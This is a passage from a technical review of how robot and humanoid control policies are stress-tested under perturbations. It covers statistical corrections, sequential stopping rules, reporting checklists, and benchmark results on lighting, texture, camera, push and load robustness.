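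HumanoidArena's perturbed results cover four policies, two trackers, seven tasks and three axes, which makes 168 comparisons with a baseline. If no perturbation had any effect, testing each comparison at a 5% threshold would still flag about eight, roughly half as losses and half as gains.

The unpaired test flags 25 losses and 2 gains in the published counts. Chance alone would produce far fewer losses, so many of the 25 must be real, although a few are probably false alarms.

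Both gains occurred for ACT with TWIST2 on the navigation task. It reached the marked zone in 8 of 60 baseline episodes (13.3%) and in 21 of 60 (35.0%) when the objects were spread more widely. In a single comparison, this would be strong evidence of a real change, because a difference this large would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time. Among 168 comparisons, however, about one such difference should occur by chance.

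ACT also did better than baseline under changed lighting (14 successes) and with the altered sign (20). It is hard to see why three unrelated changes would all help a robot find its way. A simpler explanation is that the baseline was low by chance. All three comparisons use the same 60 baseline episodes, so one unlucky set could produce three apparent improvements. A baseline that was high by chance would make a policy look fragile on every axis. The wider range may also include some easier layouts. Rerunning the baseline with new seeds would be an easy way to check whether it was low by chance.

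The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here lowering it from 5% to 0.03%. Nine losses still pass, one of them barely, but neither gain does. The correction also makes moderate losses even harder to detect. Holm's method is somewhat less strict. It applies the full correction to the strongest result, then relaxes the threshold slightly for each one after it. *PACE-Bench* (2026), a robot-arm benchmark, combines Holm's method with paired tests on 380 matched episodes.

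Testers can also plan fewer comparisons. Averaging over the seven tasks reduces the 168 comparisons to 24, each with 420 episodes per condition. If testers name those 24 as the main results before running any episodes, they can use the 168 task-level results to choose further tests.

### Deciding when to stop

If the results from 60 episodes per condition are inconclusive, a tester might run another 60 and test again. Each additional test increases the chance that random variation alone will produce a significant result. Testing five times at equal intervals, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.

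Sequential tests let the tester check the results repeatedly without this penalty. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one such test, called STEP. The tester first chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable false-alarm rate. Before the trials begin, software calculates which pairs of success counts would justify stopping at each stage, spreading the permitted risk over all the planned trials. After each trial in both conditions, the tester looks up the current counts to decide whether to stop.

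In one perturbed test, a two-armed robot cleaned up a spill with the towel and mug from its training, and then with a different towel and mug. It succeeded in 80% of 50 trials with the training objects and 28% of 50 with the new ones. The sequential methods compared in the study would have detected this loss after 7 to 14 trials per condition.

In a second experiment, a policy for putting a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68% of 100 trials when distracting objects appeared 20% of the time, and in 59% when they appeared 40% of the time. This was too few trials for any of the methods to reach a decision. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues estimate that a decision would take about 500 trials per condition if those are the true success rates. They stress that an inconclusive test does not show that the distractors are harmless.

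Much of the difficulty comes from the design, which resembles the overlapping ball positions in HumanoidArena. Raising the frequency of distractors from 20% to 40% changes only a fifth of the trials. If that fifth accounts for the whole nine-point drop, distractors cause a 45-point drop whenever they appear. Comparing trials with distractors to trials without them would then take only about 20 trials per condition. The nine-point drop is uncertain, so the reduction in trials could be much smaller, but putting distractors in every trial of one condition and none of the other usually takes less work than adding trials.

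Another way to save trials is to record more than success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, score each trial between 0 and 1 according to how much of the task the robot completed. Applied to a perturbed test, with $r_0$ for the score under the change and $r_1$ for the baseline score in the $n$th pair of trials, their method updates a running total of evidence $X$:

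$$X_n = \big(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\big)\,X_{n-1}, \qquad X_0 = 1.$$

The factor $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each pair counts, and the method adjusts it using earlier pairs only. If the change does no harm, $X$ doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the tester can stop and report a loss as soon as $X$ reaches 20. With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5 and only success or failure recorded, it would be enough for the baseline trial to succeed and the perturbed one to fail in eight pairs in a row, since $1.5^8 \approx 26$. Pairs with the same outcome leave $X$ unchanged, but partial scores make such ties rarer.

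In simulated trials of a fruit-placing task, this method separated two policies after 10 trials each, while STEP needed 40 using only success or failure. Across five simulated tasks, it used about 70% fewer trials than a fixed plan of 200 per policy per task. The reduction was smaller on physical robots, and on one task neither kind of score was enough to reach a decision.

Partial scores also reduce the floor effect. A policy that almost never gets the hammer into the basket may still reach the desk and pick up the hammer, so a perturbation can visibly lower its partial score. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a pancake-serving policy that succeeded in 4 of 23 attempts but flipped the pancake every time. However, a partial score measures average progress, which a change could reduce without affecting how often the robot finishes. The tester needs to choose the stages and their weights before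 seeing any results.

Both sequential methods assume that trials are independent and drawn from the same set of conditions. This assumption fails if a physical robot's motors warm up over the course of testing, or if a simulation runs all the easy starts first. Alternating baseline and perturbed trials and randomizing the order of starting positions removes much of the problem.

### What to report

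Kress-Gazit and colleagues asked for counts, explicit success criteria and descriptions of failures in 2024. For a perturbed humanoid test, a minimum report would contain:

- the number of episodes, successes and falls for every task and condition, including the baseline;
- the success criterion, the fall rule and the time limit, all fixed before the test;
- the range of each change in physical units, and the share of perturbed episodes that lie outside the training range;
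- the number of different textures, objects or rooms behind each result;
- the success rate under the changed condition and the absolute drop, each with a 95% interval, plus retention where the baseline is high enough to support it;
- the meaning of every ± figure;
- whether baseline and perturbed episodes share their starts, with a log of seeds and outcomes so that others can run a paired test;
- the number of separately trained copies of each policy;
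- the number of comparisons made, the ones planned in advance, and any correction applied;
- the rule for deciding when to stop;
- the most common ways in which the robot failed, with counts.

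## What perturbed tests show that baseline success rates hide

On average, HumanoidArena's eight combinations of policy and tracker succeeded in 46.5% of baseline episodes. The average fell to 37.4% under the directional light, to 37.9% with an altered item in the scene (the benchmark's "semantic" test), and to 44.1% with objects spread over a wider area. Each success rate in the table is a percentage of 420 episodes over the seven tasks.

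| Tracker and policy | Baseline | Lighting | Altered item | Object position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWIST2, ACT | 39.0 | 32.1 | 36.4 | 39.5 |
| TWIST2, Diffusion Policy | 47.1 | 44.8 | 49.3 | 43.6 |
| TWIST2, Flow Matching | 49.0 | 37.1 | 40.0 | 46.7 |
| TWIST2, π0.5 | 32.6 | 26.2 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| SONIC, ACT | 47.6 | 37.9 | 34.5 | 43.1 |
| SONIC, Diffusion Policy | 60.0 | 48.8 | 48.6 | 61.2 |
| SONIC, Flow Matching | 45.5 | 31.7 | 30.2 | 45.2 |
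| SONIC, π0.5 | 51.2 | 40.2 | 35.5 | 44.5 |

Changed lighting lowered success for every combination. Average success fell more on the three object tasks, from 36.4% to 25.2%, than on the four scene tasks, from 54.1% to 46.5%. This may be because a ball or a hammer is small in the camera image and the robot has to locate it precisely, while a sofa leaves more room for error. Wider object positions lowered success by 2.4 points, which is about as large as the margin of error. This small drop is also weak evidence of robustness, because many of those episodes still started from positions inside the training range.

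Few of the extra failures were falls. The average fall rate was 6.9% at baseline, 7.6% under changed lighting, 5.7% with wider positions and 5.1% with altered items. Most of the robots that failed the task stayed upright.

Perturbed tests can also show which policy to choose when the baseline results are too close to tell. With TWIST2, Flow Matching leads Diffusion Policy by two points at baseline, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But Diffusion Policy leads by nearly 8 points under changed lighting and by 9 with altered items, so it is the better choice for a building where the light or the furnishings will differ from the training scenes.

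### One retextured door

Half of the average loss on the altered-item axis comes from a single task. Across the eight combinations, success at opening the door fell from 65.4% to 35.0% when the door had a new texture. On the other six tasks, the average loss was about 5 points. Even the door's own average combines policies that hardly noticed the new surface with policies that almost always failed:

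| Tracker and policy | Original door | New lighting | New texture | Wider positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWIST2, ACT | 50.0 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 48.3 |
| TWIST2, Diffusion Policy | 68.3 | 68.3 | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| TWIST2, Flow Matching | 76.7 | 65.0 | 23.3 | 80.0 |
| TWIST2, π0.5 | 28.3 | 31.7 | 6.7 | 31.7 |
| SONIC, ACT | 78.3 | 63.3 | 56.7 | 68.3 |
| SONIC, Diffusion Policy | 85.0 | 71.7 | 78.3 | 81.7 |
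| SONIC, Flow Matching | 70.0 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 83.3 |
| SONIC, π0.5 | 66.7 | 63.3 | 8.3 | 63.3 |

Flow Matching's success rate on the door task fell from 76.7% to 23.3% with TWIST2 and from 70.0% to 3.3% with SONIC, while Diffusion Policy's fell by 12 and 7 points. Flow Matching had the highest baseline success rate of the four policies on this task with TWIST2, so the baseline did not indicate this weakness. The seven-task average also hides that most of the loss came from the door task. With TWIST2, Flow Matching's average fell 9 points on this axis, but it would have fallen less than 2 without that task.

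A plausible cause is the image encoder, the network that turns a camera image into features for the rest of the policy. Wang, Xie and colleagues used ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, for ACT and Diffusion Policy. Flow Matching uses CLIP ViT-B/16, a larger network pretrained to match images with captions, and π0.5 starts from its own pretrained weights. If an encoder represents the new surface very differently from the old one, the rest of the policy receives features that did not occur in training. An unlucky training run is a less likely explanation, because the team trained a separate model for each tracker, and both Flow Matching models and both π0.5 models failed.

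The study does not test this explanation, and the policies differ in other ways. Flow Matching and π0.5 both generate actions by flow matching, and Diffusion Policy's learning rate was four to five times theirs. ResNet-18 does not guarantee robustness either, since ACT with SONIC fell from 73.3% to 21.7% success at sitting on the sofa when only the texture of the room's walls changed. Retraining Flow Matching with ResNet-18 and Diffusion Policy with CLIP, then testing both on the retextured door, would show how much the encoder matters.

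π0.5 with SONIC lost 58 points to the new texture but only 3 to the new lighting. Both changes affect only how the scene looks, so a good result on one kind of visual change is a poor guide to another.

### Seven shifts in HUMANO-Plus

In *HUMANO*, GR00T N1.7 had the highest baseline success rate, 28.5%, but averaged 20.0% in the perturbed tests. The table lists success rates in per cent, with retention calculated from the baseline and the average.

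| Condition | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | Ψ0 | ACT | Flow Matching | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28.5 | 23.9 | 15.2 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| Distractor | 21.8 | 21.1 | 10.4 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Lighting | 24.7 | 20.1 | 12.3 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Background | 28.5 | 22.0 | 12.8 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| Camera | 11.0 | 14.3 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Language | 26.9 | 23.0 | 13.2 | 11.3 | 9.3 | 4.3 |
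| Blur | 10.3 | 8.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Robot start | 17.0 | 15.7 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 2.1 |
| Average of the shifts | 20.0 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| Retention | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

Which policy is most robust depends on the measure. Diffusion Policy has the smallest absolute drop, 2.1 points, because its baseline success rate was already low. π0.5 has the highest retention. GR00T N1.7 has the largest drop, 8.5 points, but still succeeds most often under changed conditions. For a user who needs the task done, it is the best of the six in most conditions.

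The retention figures overstate the robustness of ACT and Diffusion Policy, which receive no instructions and so cannot be affected by changes in wording. Without the language axis, ACT's retention falls to 0.40 and Diffusion Policy's to 0.47, while π0.5's is 0.71 and GR00T N1.7's is 0.66. The gap between the three VLA models and these two policies is then wider than in the table.

GR00T N1.7's average loss of 8.5 points also combines results that differ widely by condition. It lost nothing in unfamiliar rooms and 4 points under changed lighting, but blurred images cut its success rate by nearly two-thirds. Other policies show much the same pattern. Averaged over all six policies, success was 15.4% at baseline, 14.6% in new rooms, 5.9% with a turned camera and 3.9% with blurred images.

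*HUMANO* suggests that the variety of rooms in the training data may explain the small loss from new backgrounds. HumanoidArena's sofa results fit that suggestion, since changing only the wall texture reduced the success rate of ACT with SONIC by more than two-thirds. The two benchmarks differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion, but demonstrations from more rooms are a cheap remedy to try. Some of the blurred test images are too blurred for any policy to find a small object in them, which may explain the loss under blur.

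With the camera turned, π0.5 succeeded in 14.3% of episodes and GR00T N1.7 in 11.0%, a gap well beyond chance with 2,500 episodes each. π0.5 is therefore the better choice for a robot whose camera mount tends to slip, even though its baseline success rate is lower.

### New tasks in LocoManiLab

All the tests so far change a task's surroundings but not the task itself. Wang, Han and colleagues also tested their twelve policies on 123 tasks that were absent from training, set in familiar rooms, and on another 11 tasks in unfamiliar rooms. None of the results below include visual perturbation.

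| Policy | Seen tasks (%) | Unseen tasks (%) | Retention on unseen tasks | Unseen scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XR-1 | 80.2 | 25.2 | 0.31 | 8.2 |
| DM0.5 | 77.9 | 16.6 | 0.21 | 15.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 68.2 | 11.5 | 0.17 | 6.4 |
| π0.5 | 67.7 | 13.3 | 0.20 | 11.8 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 53.7 | 10.5 | 0.20 | 8.2 |
| SmolVLA | 45.7 | 4.1 | 0.09 | 3.6 |
| Fast-WAM | 40.7 | 5.5 | 0.14 | 2.7 |
| PRTS | 35.7 | 5.7 | 0.16 | 2.7 |
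| Ψ0 | 32.1 | 4.1 | 0.13 | 0.0 |
| StarVLA-α | 30.6 | 3.3 | 0.11 | 2.7 |
| X-VLA | 30.3 | 3.7 | 0.12 | 2.7 |
| Diffusion Policy | 14.7 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.0 |

All twelve policies did worse on unseen tasks than on seen tasks under High, the strongest visual preset. On average, they succeeded in 48.1% of episodes on seen tasks without the preset, 32.0% on seen tasks under it, and 8.8% on unseen tasks. XR-1's success rate fell by 25 points under High, to 55.0%, and by 55 points on unseen tasks.

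The two losses don't measure quite the same thing, because the visual test uses the baseline tasks, while the unseen tasks may be harder. To separate novelty from difficulty, a tester could train a second copy of each policy on the unseen tasks and check how well it performs them. The 55-point gap is probably too wide for difficulty alone to explain, but part of it may reflect harder tasks rather than poor generalisation.

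Unseen tasks also differ in how closely they resemble the training tasks. *HUMANO* tested GR00T N1.7 on three tasks outside its training set, with 25 attempts each. The policy closed a drawer in 84% of attempts, picked up a pear in 8%, and never stood a fallen bottle upright. Its drawer result is far above its average on the training tasks. Closing a drawer takes little more than an approach and a push, which the training data contain in other forms. Righting a bottle takes a grasp, a turn of the wrist and a stable release, and the demonstrations may never have shown that sequence. A single "unseen task" score therefore depends heavily on which tasks the designers left out of training.

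### What the baseline still predicts

The policies in the LocoManiLab table rank in roughly the same order in the seen and unseen columns. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is about 0.95. *HUMANO*'s results are similar, with only ACT and Flow Matching changing places under shift and ending up 0.3 points apart.

The order holds partly because these policies differ so much, with baselines in LocoManiLab ranging from 14.7% to 80.2%. A policy that often fails to grasp a familiar cup will probably fail with an unfamiliar one too. The order is less reliable for policies that rank close together. For example, SmolVLA beat PRTS by 10 points on seen tasks but fell slightly behind it on unseen ones.

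The baseline success rate is much worse at predicting how often a policy will succeed under changed conditions. On unseen tasks, the twelve policies kept an average of 18% of their baseline success rate. Applying that average to each baseline would predict 14.6% for XR-1, which reached 25.2%, and 8.3% for SmolVLA, which reached 4.1%. XR-1 and DM0.5 had nearly the same success rate on seen tasks but differed by 9 percentage points on unseen ones. The 18% average also wouldn't help predict success under visual changes, since the same policies kept about two-thirds of their success under the strongest visual preset.

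### Earlier tests on robot arms

The case against relying on baseline scores developed largely around LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm picks up groceries, opens drawers and moves bowls. Many VLA models score above 90% on it. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible shifts in the starting positions.

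Zhou and colleagues changed the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. Under changed positions and modified tasks, success rates above 90% fell sharply, in many cases to zero. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks with moved objects, while two earlier VLA models, OpenVLA and π0, scored zero on that group.

The robots' movements revealed as much as the scores. When the team replaced the salad dressing with a can of soup, a policy told to pick up the dressing grasped the can. When they removed the dressing altogether, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. Replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed the motion. A policy that could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks failed when one instruction combined them.

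*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, nearly the same seven that HUMANO later used. It reports drops in success from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. Averaged over the ten models, success fell from 90.6% to 28.5% when the camera was moved and to 30.5% when the arm started in a different pose. New backgrounds and reworded instructions lowered success less, as in HUMANO.

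The models also differed widely. OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA, still succeeded in 59.7% of attempts when the external camera moved, but a version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8%. The wrist view had not changed, so the model with the wrist camera still had one familiar image. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external camera, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43 to 67% of attempts. HumanoidArena's policies use only the robot's forward-facing camera, so they have no second view to rely on.

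By October 2026, results on LIBERO-Plus looked considerably better. Ma, Chen and colleagues (*RoboSeed*, 2026) trained a version of a newer VLA model, ABot-M0, on LIBERO and scored 96.75% there. Without further training, the same model succeeded in 80.0% of the 10,030 changed episodes in LIBERO-Plus. The best of the ten earlier models averaged about 73% across the seven kinds of change, and the ten together averaged 52%. The newer model again did worst when the arm's starting pose (60.8%) or the camera (65.7%) changed, compared with about 94% or more for changes in background and lighting. Ma and colleagues did not run LIBERO-PRO, so their results don't show whether the model could handle that benchmark's larger displacements.

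### Equal baselines and different weaknesses

A baseline test can't distinguish between models that all score close to 100%. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLA models under 22 changes, including blurred images, delayed motor commands and noisy joint readings. GR00T N1.7 and AVA-VLA both scored 95.0% at baseline, but under the changes they averaged 57.4% and 49.7% respectively.

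The equal baselines are weak evidence that the two models perform equally, because each comes from 200 episodes and is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 91% to 97%. The gap under perturbation rests on 13,200 episodes per model. Roughly 3 of its 7.7 points come from one of the 22 changes, which adds one or two unrelated clauses to an otherwise intact instruction. AVA-VLA almost always failed this test, even with a single added clause, while GR00T N1.7 kept more than half of its success. The gap therefore partly reflects how AVA-VLA handles long instructions and would be smaller for a user who keeps them short.

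Other models had equally narrow weaknesses. UniVLA kept about 60% of its baseline success under image noise and camera shake, but only 2% under motion blur. Its average over the ten visual changes does not show this specific weakness to blur.

TBD-VLA, another of the seven, kept about 68% of its baseline success at each of three strengths of motion blur. Chen and colleagues treat this as an initial loss followed by a flat response. However, it would be odd for a slight blur to reduce successes by a third and a blur three times as wide to reduce them no further. Something else may differ between the baseline and perturbed episodes. Running the perturbation software with the blur set to zero would show whether it does, and any benchmark could include this control with little extra work.

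### What counts as memorisation

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the high LIBERO scores largely reflect rote memorisation of motions and layouts. *MaskVLA* (2026) similarly attributes memorised trajectories to fine-tuning for tens of thousands of steps on limited data. HumanoidArena also trains this way, using 100 short demonstrations per task and 100,000 steps of 64 samples, so each recorded moment passes through the network about 100 times. Whether a collapse in success proves memorisation depends on how one defines the term.

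A policy that has memorised a motion in the strictest sense replays it whatever the camera shows, so changes in appearance would not affect it. Flow Matching's sharp drop in success at the retextured door is therefore evidence against blind replay, as is the near-total failure of Fei and colleagues' models when every camera was black. Wang, Xie and colleagues reasonably draw the same conclusion from the football robot that followed the ball after a weak first kick.

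A policy can still rely too heavily on where things usually are. Suppose an object stands a distance $d$ from its usual place, and the robot's hand shifts by $kd$ in response. A policy that ignores the move has $k = 0$, and one that follows it fully has $k = 1$. The hand misses by $(1-k)d$, so if the gripper tolerates an error of up to $\varepsilon$, the grasp can succeed only when

$$d \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-k}.$$

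If a task tolerates errors of up to 2 centimetres, a policy that ignores changes in the object's position fails once the object has moved more than 2 centimetres. A policy that adjusts for 80% of the shift succeeds for shifts of up to 10 centimetres. Both score zero in a test that moves every object by 20 centimetres, even though the second policy has learned most of the skill and the first has only memorised a location.

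Besides success rates, Zhou and colleagues report that the arm headed for the object's old position even after small shifts, which suggests a low $k$. But they also report that OpenVLA and π0 collapsed only once the shift exceeded 0.2 units, and π0.5 at about 0.4. If those units are metres, the policies must have been following the object at least part of the way, because no gripper could grasp an object it missed by that much. Logging where the hand ends up at each displacement would show how far the policies follow the object. On a humanoid kicking a ball, the tester could log where the robot plants its supporting foot.

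The empty-air grasp is limited evidence that the policy ignores the bottle's position, because a policy that follows a visible bottle might also reach for a missing one. LIBERO's demonstrations show the arm completing a task, so a policy trained on them has no example of declining one. When the bottle is missing, the policy's best guess may be to reach for the bottle's most common position. The test does show that the policy doesn't check that the object is there before it acts, which matters for safety whatever the cause.

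A policy may also ignore its instructions. Such a policy can still pass a test with reworded instructions, so passing is little evidence that it understands them. Fei and colleagues therefore removed the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of LIBERO tasks. When they instead asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the soup, success fell almost to zero and the arm tended to go for the original object. If each scene in training always came with the same request, the policy could identify the task from the scene alone and had no reason to learn from the words. It is fair to say that such a policy has memorised which task goes with each scene, even if it locates the soup well.

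RoboSeed's result shows that narrow demonstrations don't make a collapse inevitable. ABot-M0 also learned these tasks from LIBERO's demonstrations, yet it kept most of its success when the scenes changed. Its separate network for extracting the scene's geometry may help, but Ma and colleagues did not test the model without that network.

The right fix depends on which fault the test reveals. A policy that adjusts most of the way to an object's new position probably needs demonstrations from a wider area. A policy that identifies the task from the scene rather than the instruction needs demonstrations that pair the same scene with different instructions, and adding more object positions would not fix that fault.

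## Testing the low-level tracker by itself

The perturbed tests described so far leave the physics unchanged, so they don't show whether a humanoid stays upright on a ramp, while holding a load or after a shove. Testers usually study those problems on the low-level tracker without the policy.

### A recording in place of the policy

The tester supplies a reference motion, usually a recording of a person's movement fitted to the robot's proportions. At each step the tracker receives the next part of the reference, much as it would receive a policy's intermediate actions, and software compares the robot's movement with the reference. No policy has to interpret a scene, so a misjudged distance to a ball, for example, can't cause a failure.

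Testers measure two kinds of error. Global error is the distance between the robot's body parts and their reference positions in the room. Local error leaves out the trunk's displacement, so it measures only the pose. A robot that walks with a perfect gait but ends up a metre to the left has a low local error and a high global one.

If a shove moves the robot half a metre during a tracker test, the recording that the tracker follows continues unchanged, whereas a policy with a camera could replan from the new position. The test can therefore penalise drift that a policy would have corrected.

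### One push, step by step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P-BFM*, describe a push test in enough detail to repeat it. Their controller, P-BFM, makes a simulated G1 follow reference motions. Unlike SONIC, it also uses a depth camera to adapt its steps to the ground. Each trial runs as follows:

1. The simulator places the robot on one of seven kinds of ground, such as stairs, slopes or a flat floor, at one of ten difficulty levels, and starts a ten-second reference motion.
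2. Two seconds in, a horizontal force of 50, 100, 150 or 200 newtons acts on the pelvis for 0.2 seconds.
3. The trial's seed fixes the direction of the force, so every controller gets the same direction in the same situation, at all four strengths.
4. The reference keeps running during and after the push.
5. Once the push ends, software checks at every step whether the robot's heading is within 30 degrees of the reference and its horizontal velocity within 0.5 metres per second.
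6. The robot has recovered if it meets both conditions within five seconds of the push and goes on meeting them until the ten seconds are up. A robot that never leaves these limits also counts.

The matched directions matter because a robot in mid-stride resists a push from one side better than from the other. With random directions, one controller could look steadier just because it received easier pushes.

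P-BFM recovered in 41.2% of trials on motions from its training set and in 61.4% on new motions. The new motions are probably easier, since UFO, a related controller without a camera, also did better on them (16.6% against 3.4%). PMT, which uses terrain perception, recovered in 0.5% of trials on the new motions.

PMT's result has little to do with pushes. In a further test with equal numbers of recordings from six types of motion, PMT broke the heading or velocity limit during the second before the push in 98.98% of trials, compared with 31.7% for UFO and 20.3% for P-BFM. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore warn against attributing the differences in recovery to the force alone. The test has no trials at 0 newtons to serve as a baseline for a paired comparison.

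### What this recovery measure leaves out

The criterion doesn't require the robot to return to its path, match the reference pose or even stand up. A robot with a velocity error of 0.5 metres per second is within the limit, and could drift 3.9 metres off course in the 7.8 seconds after the push. A robot lying on its side and facing the right way would count as recovered if the reference was standing still. Wang, Li and colleagues state that the result is not a general fall-recovery rate.

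The measure also depends heavily on steering. P-BFM receives an explicit target heading and velocity along with the motion. In the test with six types of motion, removing the target heading lowered recovery from 69.6% to 45.4%, while removing the depth camera lowered it only to 66.0%. A controller that keeps its balance but ends up facing the wrong way fails this test, although a policy with a camera might easily correct the heading.

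The deadline matters as well. P-BFM's recovery rate in that test was 57.0% with a three-second deadline and 69.5% with five seconds.

### Force against impulse

A force in newtons doesn't specify how hard a push is, because the effect also depends on how long the force lasts. Their product is the impulse. For a free body of mass $m$, a force $F$ lasting a time $\Delta t$ changes the velocity by

$$\Delta v = \frac{F\,\Delta t}{m}.$$

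The strongest P-BFM push, 200 newtons for 0.2 seconds, has an impulse of 40 newton-seconds. It would change the speed of a 35-kilogram G1 by about 1.1 metres per second, while the weakest push would change it by about 0.3 metres per second.

A simple model of balance turns these speeds into steps. Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, use the capture point, the place where a robot would have to step to come to rest. For a robot with its centre of mass at height $h$ and moving at speed $v$, this point lies a distance

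$$d = \frac{v}{\sqrt{g/h}}$$

ahead of the centre of mass, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With a centre of mass 0.7 metres up, the weakest push moves the capture point by about 8 centimetres, which may still be under the foot. The strongest moves it by about 31 centimetres, so the robot has to step.

Two pushes with the same impulse can differ in how hard they are to resist. A force of 200 newtons for 0.2 seconds and a force of 40 newtons for one second both give 40 newton-seconds. To resist a steady force $F$ at height $h$ without stepping, a robot of mass $m$ has to shift the pressure under its feet by roughly $Fh/(mg)$, which is 8 centimetres for 40 newtons and 41 centimetres for 200. The weaker push also gives the robot a full second to react. A report should therefore state the force, its duration and where on the body it acts.

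Poddar and colleagues trained a Unitree H1-2 humanoid to withstand pushes and to get up after a fall, without using a reference motion. In simulation, the robot recovered most easily from pushes low on the body and least easily from pushes well above the centre of mass, because a high push also rotates the body.

They also varied the starting posture. Without a push, the robot ended up standing every time, whether it started standing, squatting, kneeling, sitting or lying on its back. With a 200-newton push, it still recovered in more than half of the trials that began standing or squatting. When it started sitting or lying, it recovered in less than 25% of trials once the force exceeded 100 newtons. The study gives no duration for these test forces, so they can't be compared with P-BFM's.

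Success here means the centre of mass rises above 0.85 metres and stays there for at least a second, with little vertical movement and the torso within 72 degrees of vertical. A robot lying on its side would not qualify, but the robot does not have to return to a particular heading or speed. Robots that started on their backs took up to nine seconds to get up after strong pushes, and recoveries that slow would have counted as failures under P-BFM's five-second deadline.

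### Hand loads and unseen slopes

A load pulls on the robot for the whole motion, so the robot has to keep compensating for it. In *BRACE*, Harithas, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied a constant force of 0 to 20 newtons to each hand of a simulated G1, in a random direction that stayed fixed throughout the episode. Twenty newtons is about the weight of two kilograms. The reference motion came from a person who carried nothing, and the tracker had no measurement of the load.

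On flat ground without a load, BRACE did about as well as SONIC and the other trackers. With a 20-newton load, its success rate was 10.7 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. The other trackers' global error more than doubled as the load grew, but BRACE's local error stayed within 10% of SONIC's. SONIC therefore kept the right pose while the load dragged it away from its intended position, so a test that measured only the pose would have missed most of this failure.

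The second test put the robots on slopes of 4.6 to 17.7 degrees. The reference still assumed a level floor, so each tracker had to infer the slope from joint and tilt readings. BRACE now led even without a load, and by 22.9 points at 20 newtons. In a separate task, the robots had to press with a set force of 3 to 9 newtons per hand. At 9 newtons, BRACE led by 5.7 points on flat ground and 33.7 on slopes. The study's headline gain of 18.25 points is the average of the four leads at the heaviest setting, so it doesn't describe ordinary use with empty hands.

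Harithas and colleagues trained BRACE on loads of up to 20 newtons and on uneven ground. Tests under these conditions are therefore baseline tests for BRACE, though they would be perturbed tests for a tracker that hadn't been trained under those conditions. The results are good evidence that this training works, but they don't show how BRACE would handle a load of 30 newtons.

To succeed, the robot must keep the heights of its torso, wrists and ankles within 0.25 metres of the reference, and its torso's orientation within 1 radian (57 degrees), throughout the motion. On flat ground, the torso's average horizontal distance from its reference position must also be at most 0.5 metres. If a load pushes the robot a metre sideways without upsetting its balance, the robot fails this test but could pass P-BFM's.

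Another rule could reverse the ranking. For a robot that works next to people, giving way to a force may be better than resisting it. Do, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *CompliantWBC*, score a tracker against a target that moves with the force $f$:

$$x_{\text{target}} = x_{\text{ref}} + \frac{f}{K},$$

where $K$ is the chosen stiffness (a matrix in the full version). At 200 newtons per metre, a force of 20 newtons should move the hand by 10 centimetres. A tracker that holds the hand perfectly still has an error of 10 centimetres on this measure and none on BRACE's. CompliantWBC came within 2.58 centimetres of its moving target in simulation. The comparison includes TWIST2 as an example of a stiff tracker, and a poor score for TWIST2 on this measure would not mean that it lacks balance.

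### Joints that behave differently

A physical robot's joints can also differ from the simulated ones in ways that training never varied. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, using a simulated TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall that weighs about 100 kilograms. Its controller follows a walking velocity instead of a full reference motion.

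The experiment compared three ways of training for robustness. Domain randomisation varies properties such as mass and joint damping. Random force injection adds random torques at the joints. In the new method, a small network with random weights produces torques that depend on the robot's state, so each training episode has its own consistent pattern of disturbance. The table gives the average speed in metres per second when the commanded speed was 0.8.

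| Training method | Normal joints | Maximum damping and friction | Springs added to joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Random force injection | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| State-dependent torques | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The middle condition uses the limits of the range covered by domain randomisation. The springs are outside every method's training range, because they pull each joint back towards its starting angle, and no simulator setting varied in training has this effect. Their stiffness is 250 newton-metres per radian. Two of the three controllers trained with domain randomisation fell, and the other stood still.

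Both torque-based methods trained with disturbances of up to 50 newton-metres, which is the torque a spring exerts when a joint has turned by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the new method's advantage. But only the new method's training torques depend on the robot's posture, as a spring's pull does. The absolute speeds need more caution, because in another test with normal joints and the same command, the typical speed error under domain randomisation was 0.20 metres per second, which doesn't fit an average speed of 0.42.

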